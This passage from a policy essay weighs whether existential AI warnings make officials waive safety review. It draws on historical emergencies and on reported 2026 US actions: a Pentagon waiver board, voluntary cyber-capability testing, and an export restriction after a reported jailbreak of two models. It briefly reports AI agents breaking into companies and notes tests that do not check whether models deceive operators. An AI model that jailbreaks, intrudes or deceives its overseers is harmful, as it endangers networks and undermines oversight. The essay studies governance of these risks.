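With these numbers the ordinary framing does better, although it is less likely to get review adopted. The two framings break even when 0.6 × (1 − *w*) = 0.36, which gives *w* = 0.4. The existential framing does better if officials waive the resulting review less than 40% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the adoption figures. If existential warnings raised the chance of adoption to 0.8, the break-even waiver rate would rise to 55%. If they did no better than ordinary arguments, the break-even rate would fall to 10%. Below an adoption rate of 0.36, the existential framing would do worse than ordinary arguments even if nobody granted a waiver. The message tests give some reason to doubt that the existential framing has any advantage with the public, though persuading a few legislators could matter more than poll results.

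The model also treats every review as equally good. Frightened legislators might demand stricter tests, and a review only 20% more effective would make up the difference between 0.30 and 0.36. The model counts a waived review as zero, the same as no review, but it could be worse than none if the public assumed that somebody had done the tests. It could also be better, because the next administration could still enforce the law. And advocates do not really choose between two framings, because many people argue for safety review at once, and officials will hear one group's careful case for product testing alongside another group's warning of extinction.

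The most important omission is why officials waive reviews. The table rests on the assumption that the existential framing itself raises the waiver rate from 10% to 50%. But officials may waive reviews because they fear China, and they might fear China just as much if nobody had mentioned extinction. In that case, they would also waive the ordinary review half the time. Its effective rate would drop to 0.20, and the existential framing, still at 0.30, would be the better choice.

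## Earlier cases in which emergencies changed review and regulation

Earlier emergencies offer some evidence of how often alarm leads officials to drop a review, a factual question that invented numbers cannot answer. Three cases are worth examining in detail: the US debate over internet privacy around September 2001, the European energy crisis of 2022, and the UN Security Council's decision to take up HIV/AIDS in 2000. The questions for each case are who raised the alarm, which check on governments or companies was at stake, what happened to that check, and whether the alarm was the reason.

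### Internet privacy and September 11

In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, asked Congress for an internet privacy law. The law would have required commercial websites to tell visitors what data they collected, give them a choice about further uses of it, let them see and correct it, and keep it reasonably secure.

The commission had hoped for years that the industry would do this by itself. In 1998 it found that 92% of websites collected personal information and only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. A year later most commissioners still wanted to give companies more time, but by 2000 they had lost patience. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported that 88% of a random sample of sites posted some privacy disclosure, but only 20% of those collecting personal data followed all four practices even in part.

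The FTC commissioners argued that customers' privacy fears were bad for business, and cited an estimate that these fears had cost online shops as much as $2.8 billion in 1999. Nobody at the FTC claimed that survival was at stake, so this was normal politics, and it seemed to be working. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing three days after the report came out, and FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest* described most members as open to some kind of law, although they had no particular bill to consider.

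Within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave investigators wider access to communications records. Shoshana Zuboff argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that the attacks ended the push for privacy law. Intelligence agencies now wanted the kind of data that companies like Google were gathering, and limits on collection would have restricted the agencies too. On this account, a security claim displaced regulation that a different group was seeking. Privacy advocates had not raised the alarm about terrorism, and they could not have prevented this outcome by choosing different words.

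The timing is consistent with the September 11 attacks having ended the FTC's push for a privacy law, but other explanations also fit. The FTC had approved its report by only three votes to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, Swindle called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and saw no good reason to give up on self-regulation. George W. Bush then won the presidency, and in June 2001 he replaced the chairman who had led the majority with Timothy Muris, a Republican. The majority for a privacy law was therefore gone three months before the attacks. That October, Muris announced that the FTC would enforce existing law more vigorously instead of asking for a new one. His reasons did not depend on the attacks. He thought it was too soon to write a workable statute, and pointed to the incomprehensible privacy notices that banks had been mailing out under a recent law.

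Efforts to pass privacy legislation also continued for a while after the September 11 attacks. In May 2002 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an online privacy bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In July 2002 the EU adopted a directive on privacy in electronic communications, though it let governments make exceptions for national security. The comparison is loose because Europe had not been attacked, but both cases suggest that legislators could still work on privacy while they were concerned about terrorism.

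The attacks probably made a privacy law less likely, because they took up Congress's attention and gave security agencies a stake in data collection, but it's much harder to show that a law would have passed without them. The FTC's proposal never became a rule, so nobody had to waive anything. Unlike a proposal, an existing requirement doesn't fail simply because Congress is busy with something else, since it stays in force until somebody removes it, suspends it or stops enforcing it.

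### Wind farms and Russian gas

Since 1985, European law has required developers of many large projects to study the environmental effects, and authorities to consult the public, before construction begins. Environmental groups have defended these assessments ever since. Many of the same groups came to describe climate change as an emergency, and the European Parliament declared one in November 2019. The same movement therefore wanted both slow, careful review of projects and recognition that time was running out. People who warn about extinction from AI and ask for safety testing are in roughly the same position.

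In December 2022 the review gave way. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/2577* (2022) allowed member states to exempt renewable energy projects, along with the storage and power lines they needed, from environmental impact assessment. States could also drop a separate assessment of harm to protected species. (The Council is the body in which ministers from the member governments meet to make EU law.)

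To qualify for the exemption, a project had to be in an area set aside for renewables or power lines, and the government had to have carried out a strategic environmental assessment of that whole area, which examines a plan instead of a single project. Officials still had to require protective measures on the basis of existing data. If no suitable measures were available, the developer had to pay into a species protection program. Solar panels on roofs and other artificial structures were automatically exempt from impact assessment. The regulation would lapse after 18 months.

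#### Which emergency was it?

In the regulation's 24 introductory paragraphs, the Council wrote mostly about gas. It began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and "weaponisation of the gas supply", and described renewable energy as "forming a defence against Russia's actions". Gas prices had risen above €300 per megawatt-hour that summer, and a complete halt in Russian supplies looked possible. Only a few of the paragraphs mention climate, as a further benefit of building wind and solar plants.

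The regulation's legal basis also concerned energy. Article 122 of the EU's treaty lets the Council act quickly, without the European Parliament, when severe difficulties arise in supplying products such as energy. The Parliament, which had declared a climate emergency, therefore had no vote on the regulation.

Two groups of associations asked the Council to reconsider the measures, partly on the grounds that these were really environmental law and should have gone through Parliament. In *The Council's reply in relation to the requests for internal review* (2023), the Council insisted that the measures were "of a primarily economic nature" and had only an "ancillary effect" on environmental and climate policy. This statement deserves some suspicion, because the Council had reason to play down a climate motive that would have helped the challengers, and it acknowledged elsewhere in the reply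 that it had weighed the benefits for the climate.

But there is better evidence that the energy crisis was enough by itself. In May 2022 Germany passed a law that let some floating terminals for liquefied natural gas skip environmental impact assessment, and gas terminals are not a climate measure. Climate policy probably helps to explain why the EU wanted to replace Russian gas with wind and solar power, and why it was easy to win support for speeding up those projects, but it does not seem to have been the reason for suspending the review.

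#### What became of the exemption

Few governments used the exemption. Fourteen member states commented on it for the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2023), and only three had applied it. Germany was the most enthusiastic, and the European association of grid operators estimated that most German grid projects using the exemption could save an average of seven months. One government, apparently Germany's, warned that letting the provision lapse could delay about 41 gigawatts of onshore wind power by around two years. The Commission admitted that it was hard to separate the regulation's effects from those of high energy prices and subsidies.

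BirdLife, a conservation group, complained that the exemptions made planning less transparent and gave local people less of a say. Climate Action Network Europe, which campaigns for faster climate policy, pointed out that strategic assessments vary widely in quality. It also reported that legislators in one country had exempted nine hydropower plants from assessment despite their significant environmental impacts. According to the group, the legislators were inspired by another part of the regulation, which presumes that renewable projects are in the overriding public interest. If that is right, the emergency rule led to exemptions for projects well outside its conditions.

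The Council extended part of the regulation once, to June 30, 2025, and then it expired. By then the EU had a permanent law on the same subject, a revised Renewable Energy Directive, which the Parliament and Council had adopted together in October 2023. Comparing the two texts gives a rough idea of what the emergency changed.

Under the permanent law, officials must screen projects in the new fast-track areas and can demand a full assessment if they find a problem. The emergency regulation had no such step. Wind and solar projects also lost their exemption from the species assessments, though grid and storage projects could keep it. But the permanent law was looser in allowing exemptions from assessments of effects on protected natural sites, which the emergency regulation had left in place. The Commission had proposed faster permits in May 2022, also in response to Russia but seven months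 before the emergency regulation, so some loosening was likely in any case. Because of the emergency, it came sooner and without Parliament's involvement or the screening.

It also made the decision harder to challenge. In November 2025, more than four months after the regulation had expired, the General Court (2025) upheld the Council's refusal to reconsider it, reasoning that the Council had acted as a legislator and that this kind of review does not cover legislation. Richelle and Bertram (2026), in *Environmental Justice in Times of Emergency*, find this unconvincing. Legislation is usually shielded from such challenges because elected representatives have approved it, but the Parliament had taken no part in this regulation. They fear that the court has created an "Aarhus-free zone" for emergency measures, a reference to the international convention that gives the public a say in environmental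 decisions.

Supporters argue that wind farms protect Europe from Russia in much the same way that others argue American AI models protect the United States from China, and both arguments treat review as a delay to defense. A wind farm helps the climate even if nobody has checked what it does to bats, so a climate campaigner might reasonably accept a waiver of review. But an untested AI model might be the very danger that people who warn about AI fear, so they don't have the same reason to accept a waiver.

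### AIDS at the Security Council

In January 2000 the UN Security Council, which normally deals with wars, held a debate on AIDS in Africa. Richard Holbrooke, the American ambassador, had pushed for it despite Russian and Chinese reluctance, and Vice President Al Gore chaired it. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* quotes Gore's warning that HIV "strikes at the military, and subverts the forces of order and peacekeeping". Many people working on the epidemic welcomed this because health ministries rarely have much influence, and they hoped a security problem would get presidents' attention.

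The resulting resolution, Resolution 1308 of July 2000, was rather mild and gave nobody emergency powers. *Dimensions of Health Security* quotes the resolution's central claim that the epidemic, if left unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". In Corry's terms, that sounds more like a risk than a threat. Most of the practical provisions were about peacekeepers, for whom the Council encouraged voluntary and confidential testing.

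In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe accepted that describing HIV/AIDS as a security threat could bring more awareness and money, but he saw several dangers. It could shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organizations that can override the civil liberties of people with HIV. Governments might give soldiers and elites treatment first, since they keep the state secure. Help for other countries would depend on the donor's national interest. Describing the disease as an overwhelming threat would also undo years of work to persuade people not to fear those who have it.

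The checks at stake were therefore patients' rights, such as consent to testing and confidentiality, and the influence that patient groups had won over policy, rather than a safety review.

The money did arrive, but it's hard to say how much the security language contributed. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* reports that overseas aid rose from $53.6 billion in 2000 to $61.1 billion in 2003, but those figures cover all kinds of aid. The biggest single commitment was President Bush's 2003 plan to spend $15 billion over five years, which he presented to Congress as "a work of mercy". The price of antiretroviral drugs had also fallen from more than $10,000 per patient a year to a few hundred dollars, which made a treatment program in Africa practical.

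There is little sign that patients lost rights because of the Security Council's involvement. Some of the harshest measures came much earlier. Cuba began confining people with HIV to sanatoriums in 1986, and the United States began barring HIV-positive visitors and immigrants in 1987. The American ban ended in 2010, a decade after Resolution 1308. In Thailand and Myanmar, organizations made up largely of people with HIV shaped the national response and rejected the security approach. Elbe was warning about what security language might encourage, and his warning may even have helped people avoid it.

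#### The review that AIDS did change

US regulators loosened their safety review of drugs in response to AIDS, years before the Security Council discussed the disease, and patients had asked for the change. In October 1988, activists from the group ACT UP surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on early evidence, such as a laboratory result that probably predicts a benefit, provided that the company later confirms the benefit in further trials. Some companies have taken a very long time to complete those trials.

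This is the clearest example here of the people who raised the alarm also causing the change in review. They were not thinking of a rival, and no security agency supported them. They were dying and preferred a drug that might not work to no drug. They did not want to abolish the review, and some of them became expert critics of the agency's trial designs.

### What carries over to AI

Each check that gave way obstructed something that people expected to end the emergency. Drug trials delayed medicines, and environmental assessments delayed a replacement for Russian gas. Proposed privacy rules would have limited the data that investigators wanted, though that case is weaker because the proposal was already in trouble. Voluntary HIV testing, which survived, didn't obstruct anything that officials urgently needed.

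For AI, this suggests that the amount of alarm matters less than what officials think will end the danger. Officials who are counting on an American model to beat China's would see a safety test as an obstacle, while those who fear losing control of the models would see it as part of the solution. The pattern comes from a handful of cases and could easily be wrong, but its prediction can be checked against what governments do.

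In none of these cases did warnings lead to a review and then help to undo it, as critics of extinction warnings describe. Congress never passed the privacy law. The European assessments were more than thirty years old when Parliament declared a climate emergency, and drug trials existed long before AIDS. The Security Council didn't set up a review. So these cases cannot show that a review won through alarm is easier to lose than one won through ordinary arguments.

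They also reveal little about how often emergencies weaken review, because cases in which nothing happened attract less attention. The Covid-19 pandemic is a partial example. In the autumn of 2020, the FDA wanted vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before seeking emergency authorization. The White House objected, since this made a vaccine before the presidential election very unlikely, but the agency kept the requirement, which officials thought they needed to maintain the public's trust. The emergency still changed the review, since the agency was using a faster procedure than usual.

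The consequences of a mistake may differ even more than the causes. A developer who builds a wind farm in the wrong place can pay for conservation elsewhere, and the FDA can withdraw a drug that turns out not to work. If the people who warn about extinction are right, some mistakes with AI would leave nobody able to correct them. An 18-month exemption, which was short for European planning law, would cover several generations of AI models.

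The European case also suggests that advocates could not protect a review just by no longer talking about extinction, since the Council suspended the assessments in response to a war and a gas shortage.

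## AI safety testing waived and imposed on security grounds in 2026

In 2026 the US government gave officials a new power to waive tests of military AI. It also arranged new tests for the most powerful commercial models, and its restrictions led one company to withdraw its two best models for 18 days. Officials cited national security for most of this, so the year is a reasonable case for studying whether security claims tend to remove safety review or add to it.

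### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War), signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. It committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers.

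Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", along with blockers in contracting and hiring. An authorization to operate is an official's decision that software is secure enough to run on a military network. The department uses test and evaluation to find out whether a system works as intended.

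The sentence is ambiguous. Hegseth may have meant that tests delay progress, or that other things delay the tests. But he ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he counted testing rules among the obstacles. Either way, he created a means of setting those rules aside by telling Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to establish a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The board could refer other obstacles to more senior officials.

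Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, Hegseth called it a "barrier removal SWAT team". He said such barriers were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the department's own account, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has written into law, such as the independent operational tests that major weapons must undergo before full production. But few laws deal specifically with AI models, and many of the department's AI rules are its own policies. One of these policies requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or field them, though even before 2026 the deputy secretary could waive that review for an urgent military need. Hegseth extended this kind of waiver power to a much wider range of rules and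 gave it to a board whose purpose is to remove them.

Hegseth's justification was military competition. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and told officials to approach disputes about risk "as if we were at war". This closely resembles Wæver's account of securitization, in which a government fighting for survival sets aside its ordinary trade-offs. Yet he wrote this before the war with Iran began, and he thought the US military was already ahead of its adversaries in using AI.

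Hegseth didn't mention extinction or name any adversary. But in May, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told a House subcommittee that the strategy supported several national defense aims, including deterring China (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

### Criticism of the board

*Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), an article in George Washington University's law faculty series, objects that the strategy turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". A program normally has to pass its tests unless somebody can justify an exception, but a board set up to remove barriers may expect the testers to justify their tests.

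The article's other main concern is that the department will be less able to use this discretion well. Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" of the models, which leaves the department to manage risks that suppliers might otherwise have limited through their usage rules. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that buys and oversees these systems. Hegseth also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it, but the article points out that contracting officers have no method for judging this.

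There is some independent evidence of a staffing problem. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. By February 2026, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions. Hegseth had signed the strategy just weeks earlier, so it can't have caused most of those vacancies. The vacancies still left fewer people to object if the board wanted to drop a test.

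### Has the board waived any tests?

There seems to be no public record of the board waiving any particular test. Hegseth did not tell the board to publish its decisions, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that it has waived none.

Michael testified alongside Stanley in May. Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, described the department's progress over ten pages and cited the Manhattan Project as an example of how fast government could move, but did not mention the board or waivers. Stanley did not mention them either, though he reported that his office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days. Both officials were keen to show that they had cut delays, so they had some reason to mention successful waivers. They may have left them out because the board had done little by then, or because they did not think skipped tests would impress Congress.

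Some testing continued. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. If so, officials did not treat Hegseth's 30-day target as a reason to skip testing. In October the Army launched Project Gatekeeper to approve vendors' software faster. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army will soon use some of the most capable AI models to speed up the security testing. This does not waive the tests, though it might make them worse if the models miss problems.

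Advice from the law firm Holland & Knight also suggested that review would be faster rather than eliminated. Its *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* told defense contractors to expect less time for testing and authorization, but warned that the department would probably keep its strict cybersecurity standards.

However, these examples are mostly about whether software is secure enough for a network. They provide little evidence about whether anyone tests how reliably a model identifies military targets, which was Khlaaf and Myers West's concern. Stanley testified that the department's AI and data systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Mistakes in that work could kill people long before a board that meets monthly could discuss them.

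The Navy has since adopted a similar strategy. Under it, an "AI War Council" would approve wartime changes to data sharing, classification and deployment rules in advance, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Writing exceptions in peacetime gives officials more time to think about them, and it means nobody has to argue for them again when a war begins.

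### Executive Order 14409

The White House meanwhile moved toward more testing of commercial models. After the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos in the spring, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence, works with other agencies on classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities.
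2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

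Developers do not have to take part. Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". His stated reasons were cybersecurity, the protection of American technology from theft, and the country's lead in AI. He did not give China or extinction as a reason.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds some overlap between Trump's new arrangement and the Biden order he revoked. Biden required developers to report the results of their own tests, whereas Trump invited them to let the government test the models directly. The new arrangement could produce better evidence, but only from developers who agree to it and only about cyber capabilities. It does not require anyone to check whether a model deceives its operators. The Service sees a broader shift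 from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

It also identifies several ways the process could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to participate, the NSA could set the threshold too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the problem. If the government collects sensitive details of many models, its computers also become a more attractive target.

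Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. He told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This instruction is more cautious than Hegseth's, but it leaves open how to establish that a system meets it.

### The 18-day shutdown

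On June 12, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing under his order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in writing that it needed a license to provide its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The two decisions did not formally conflict, because Trump's assurance covered only one section of his order and Lutnick relied on export law.

Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the government's action unprecedented.

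Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. In Rasser's account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and Lutnick's letter followed within about 24 hours. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers had also raised concerns.

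The safeguards limited the models' help with tasks such as finding weaknesses in software, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that the government had not explained its concern in detail. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the government published neither the letter nor its technical evidence.

The restriction did not fit the danger very well. If a jailbreak made the models useful for cyberattacks, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one. Lutnick restricted foreigners because he was using export controls, which apply to foreigners. Anthropic shut the models down for everybody, which arguably made the restriction more effective against hackers but did considerable harm to ordinary customers.

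It was also unclear whether the law applied. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the United States as an export. Rasser cites an objection from the *Harvard Law Review* that when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that no statute gave the government this power. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

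#### Was it retaliation?

The government and Anthropic were already in a bitter dispute. In March the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the military could use its models. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later won an appeal over the company's exclusion from military contracts. Emil Michael, whom Hegseth had told to set up the Barrier Removal Board, had publicly called Anthropic head Dario Amodei a liar with "a god-complex".

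Rasser acknowledges that some people would see the June restriction as retaliation, but does not rely on that theory. The reports about Amazon and the NSA suggest that officials had at least some security concern, and the dispute may have made them more willing to act on it against Anthropic. The two motives are hard to tell apart because there was no standard test that the company could have passed or failed.

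Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it wanted this done through a process set out in law. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations after the models' return as a fragile truce.

### The unpublished testing framework

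By early August the administration had completed the voluntary testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, cites a White House official who said the framework was ready by its deadline and that talks about next steps were under way. AI agents had broken into several companies weeks before, so the danger officials wanted to test for had already occurred.

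On August 5, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints about an "ad-hoc" strategy. The administration still had not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

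There is a good argument for keeping the test questions secret. A detailed set of hacking exercises could help attackers, and developers could train a model to pass the exercises without making it safer. But the government could publish which kinds of models the framework covers and what happens after a bad result without revealing the exercises.

Conner also calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing, although the order had ruled out a mandatory license. The June shutdown helps explain how both descriptions could be right. Companies had just seen that the government could impose an export restriction within about a day, so they had a strong incentive to accept a voluntary test. A company under that pressure can still refuse, but people outside the talks can't easily find out whether one has.

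### The White House Accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing". Outside evaluators would do some of the checking, and an independent board would supervise. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks it may damage its reputation but does not break a law, so there is no legal requirement for anyone to waive.

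The accord followed a series of AI safety failures, but Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and promised not to stifle the technology. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, presented it as evidence that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Its text refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations, so each of them could find some support in it.

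### What each security claim changed

The four questions for recognizing securitization have different answers in each case:

| Event | Claimed danger | Whose acceptance mattered | What changed | Likely without the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier Removal Board | Losing a military AI race | Pentagon leaders | The department's own testing rules became easier to waive | Quite likely, since the administration was already deregulating AI |
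| Order 14409 and the August framework | Models that help with cyberattacks | Trump, security agencies and willing developers | The government gained voluntary tests and suspended no rule | Some testing was likely, but perhaps not this arrangement |
| June 12 letter | Foreigners misusing two models with weak safeguards | A few senior officials | Anthropic lost its freedom to offer released models without a license | Unlikely, although the dispute with Anthropic may have contributed |
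| White House Accord | Recent AI safety failures | Trump and six companies | Companies made promises without changing any law | Some kind of pledge was fairly likely |

Of these, the June letter, which imposed a restriction on AI rather than a waiver, is the clearest example of an extraordinary measure. Lutnick acted within about a day, without waiting for a public debate, and used a law in a way critics thought it did not permit. No broad audience had to accept the claim first, which fits Floyd's version of the theory better than the Copenhagen School's.

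Hegseth used much more warlike language, but it is harder to say what effect it had. He could have given the board its power without it, because a department can normally waive its own policies. Trump had also ended the federal testing requirements in January 2025, long before Hegseth wrote his strategy. The language probably matters more within the Pentagon, where an official who refuses a waiver may now seem to be helping the enemy.

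The accord barely counts as securitization, because Trump did not describe the companies' models as a threat to survival. Internal controls and auditors are measures a manager would propose for an ordinary risk. Any industry trying to avoid regulation after a few months of trouble could have proposed something similar.

### Extinction, cyberattack or China?

Officials did not cite existential risk from AI to justify either waiving tests or imposing them, although the government knew about extinction warnings, which Anthropic had been giving for years. Hegseth wrote about an arms race, and Stanley connected it to China. The main reason they gave for the June order, the export restriction and the August framework was the threat of cyberattack.

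Hegseth wrote in his strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean that a system does what people intend, and The Decoder reads the sentence this way. If that reading is correct, Hegseth understood one of safety advocates' main concerns and decided that the Pentagon should accept the risk.

But Pentagon officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement between offices or policies. Hegseth used related words this way elsewhere in the strategy, for example when he asked for existing AI guidance that "aligns with" his directives. He may have meant that waiting for everyone to agree was taking too long. Neither reading supports the claim that fear of extinction persuaded him to waive tests, since he either dismissed the concern or did not mention it.

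The advocates' influence is easier to see in the new controls. For years they had asked for government access to models before release and for outside evaluators to check developers' work. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, examine their major models before and after release. Officials' immediate reason for acting was concern that the models could be used in cyberattacks, but they drew on some of these existing ideas.

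Anthropic may have contributed more directly by treating its own model as dangerous. It had limited access to Mythos to about 50 companies, a fairly strong sign that ordinary release might be unsafe. This may have encouraged officials to create a testing process, and perhaps to shut the models down when Amazon reported a flaw. Neither effect supports the argument that warnings lead to waivers, but they do suggest that a company's caution can bring government intervention it did not want.

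A critic could reply that years of existential warnings had made AI seem so powerful that Hegseth felt he had to race. This is possible, but commercial success, China's military plans and the models' performance could also have persuaded him. To show that the warnings mattered, a critic would need evidence of what changed his mind. Hegseth's published reasons show that he saw testing as a delay, but they provide no evidence that advocates had persuaded him that AI threatens survival.

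### The same department on both sides

The Defense Department's role fits the idea, suggested by earlier emergencies, that officials keep a review when they think it will help end the danger. In January, Hegseth wanted to remove obstacles, including tests, that could delay tools his own forces would use. In June, Trump gave the NSA, which is part of the department, the job of identifying models that other people could use to attack American networks. That testing could warn the department of an attack.

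Rivalry can therefore lead a government to waive one test and create another, but a few months of policy under one president are limited evidence for this explanation. The earlier pattern also suggested that officials who feared losing control of AI would want more tests. These decisions provide little evidence about that, because the officials mostly spoke of people misusing AI, even after AI agents had started breaking into systems by themselves.

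Some of the difference has a simpler explanation. Hegseth runs an organization with thousands of rules and a long history of slow purchasing, so removing rules was an obvious way to make it faster. The White House had almost no mandatory federal testing of commercial models left to remove. It could add a voluntary test without reversing much of what Trump had done in January 2025 or requiring companies to pass it.

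### Did security push review out of public view?

These events can also suggest that security claims change who controls a review and who can see it, giving a small number of officials discretion that outsiders would find hard to check. The Barrier Removal Board can waive tests without publishing its reasons. The NSA uses classified benchmarks to decide which commercial models need attention, and the government kept the framework for testing them private. Lutnick restricted two models in a letter that he did not publish.

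That reading is right about the secrecy, but security is probably only part of the reason for the discretion. This administration generally dislikes binding rules for AI companies, and without them it has to rely on voluntary agreements, informal pressure and existing emergency powers. The accord shows this, because Trump left the companies a great deal of freedom even though he did not base the agreement on a threat to national security.

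Review was not very public before 2026, either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies' agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover all the leading developers. The new framework gave security agencies a larger role in a system that was already private and mostly voluntary.

Some of the usual checks on government also continued to work. Trump's order appeared in the Federal Register, so researchers working for Congress could examine its gaps. An Anthropic customer challenged the export restriction in court. Federal investigators reported on the Pentagon's vacant oversight jobs, and lawmakers criticized the administration's approach. These checks are much less useful against undisclosed decisions, so the missing record of the board's waivers matters more than the warlike language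 in Hegseth's strategy.

The accord calls for outside evaluators, who may make some company testing more visible, depending on what the companies let them examine and publish. Even a careful audit does little for public trust if only the company and a few officials see its findings.

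## When it is justified to declare an existential threat

Most people who warn that AI could cause extinction presumably believe it, and if they have good reason to, describing the danger as milder would mislead the public. Keeping quiet in case officials react badly would mean deciding for everyone else which dangers they can be trusted to hear about. Extraordinary measures may also be right if ordinary legislation would come too late. These arguments are the best reply to the worry about extinction warnings, and evidence about waivers cannot fully rebut them, because a warning can have bad side effects and still be true.

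A doctor who finds a cancer is in a similar position. The doctor has to give the diagnosis even though some frightened patients turn to quack cures. Honesty also requires the doctor to say how certain the diagnosis is, and an honest diagnosis does not justify every treatment. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes "rhetorical" securitization, in which a speaker claims a threat and an audience at least tacitly agrees, from full securitization, in which somebody also acts differently because of it. Honesty can justify claiming a threat, but the action taken in response needs a separate justification.

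### What the original theory leaves out

The Copenhagen School's theory cannot show when it is justified to declare an existential threat, because it explains how people come to accept a threat, not whether the threat is real. Floyd, then publishing under the surname Taureck, once defended this limit. *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (Taureck, 2006) argues that the theory is about the question "what does security do?" and that critics who asked what security *should* do were asking a different question. Wæver had suggested a wider field, "securitization studies", in which scholars could argue for or against a particular securitization.

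The political theorist Jef Huysmans pointed out that if calling something a security problem helps to make it one, scholars who write about security take some part in that process. Similarly, a scientist who publishes an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is also performing a political act, even if the estimate is sincere and careful.

Floyd later set out to judge securitizations as well as describe them. *The Morality of Security* (2019) develops Floyd's theory of just securitization by adapting just war theory, the tradition of argument about when a war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. The theory requires a real threat but, like Floyd's other work, does not require an audience's consent. It covers only measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable.

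### Floyd's criteria

*Symposium introduction* contains Floyd's own summary of the criteria. Five of them concern starting a securitization:

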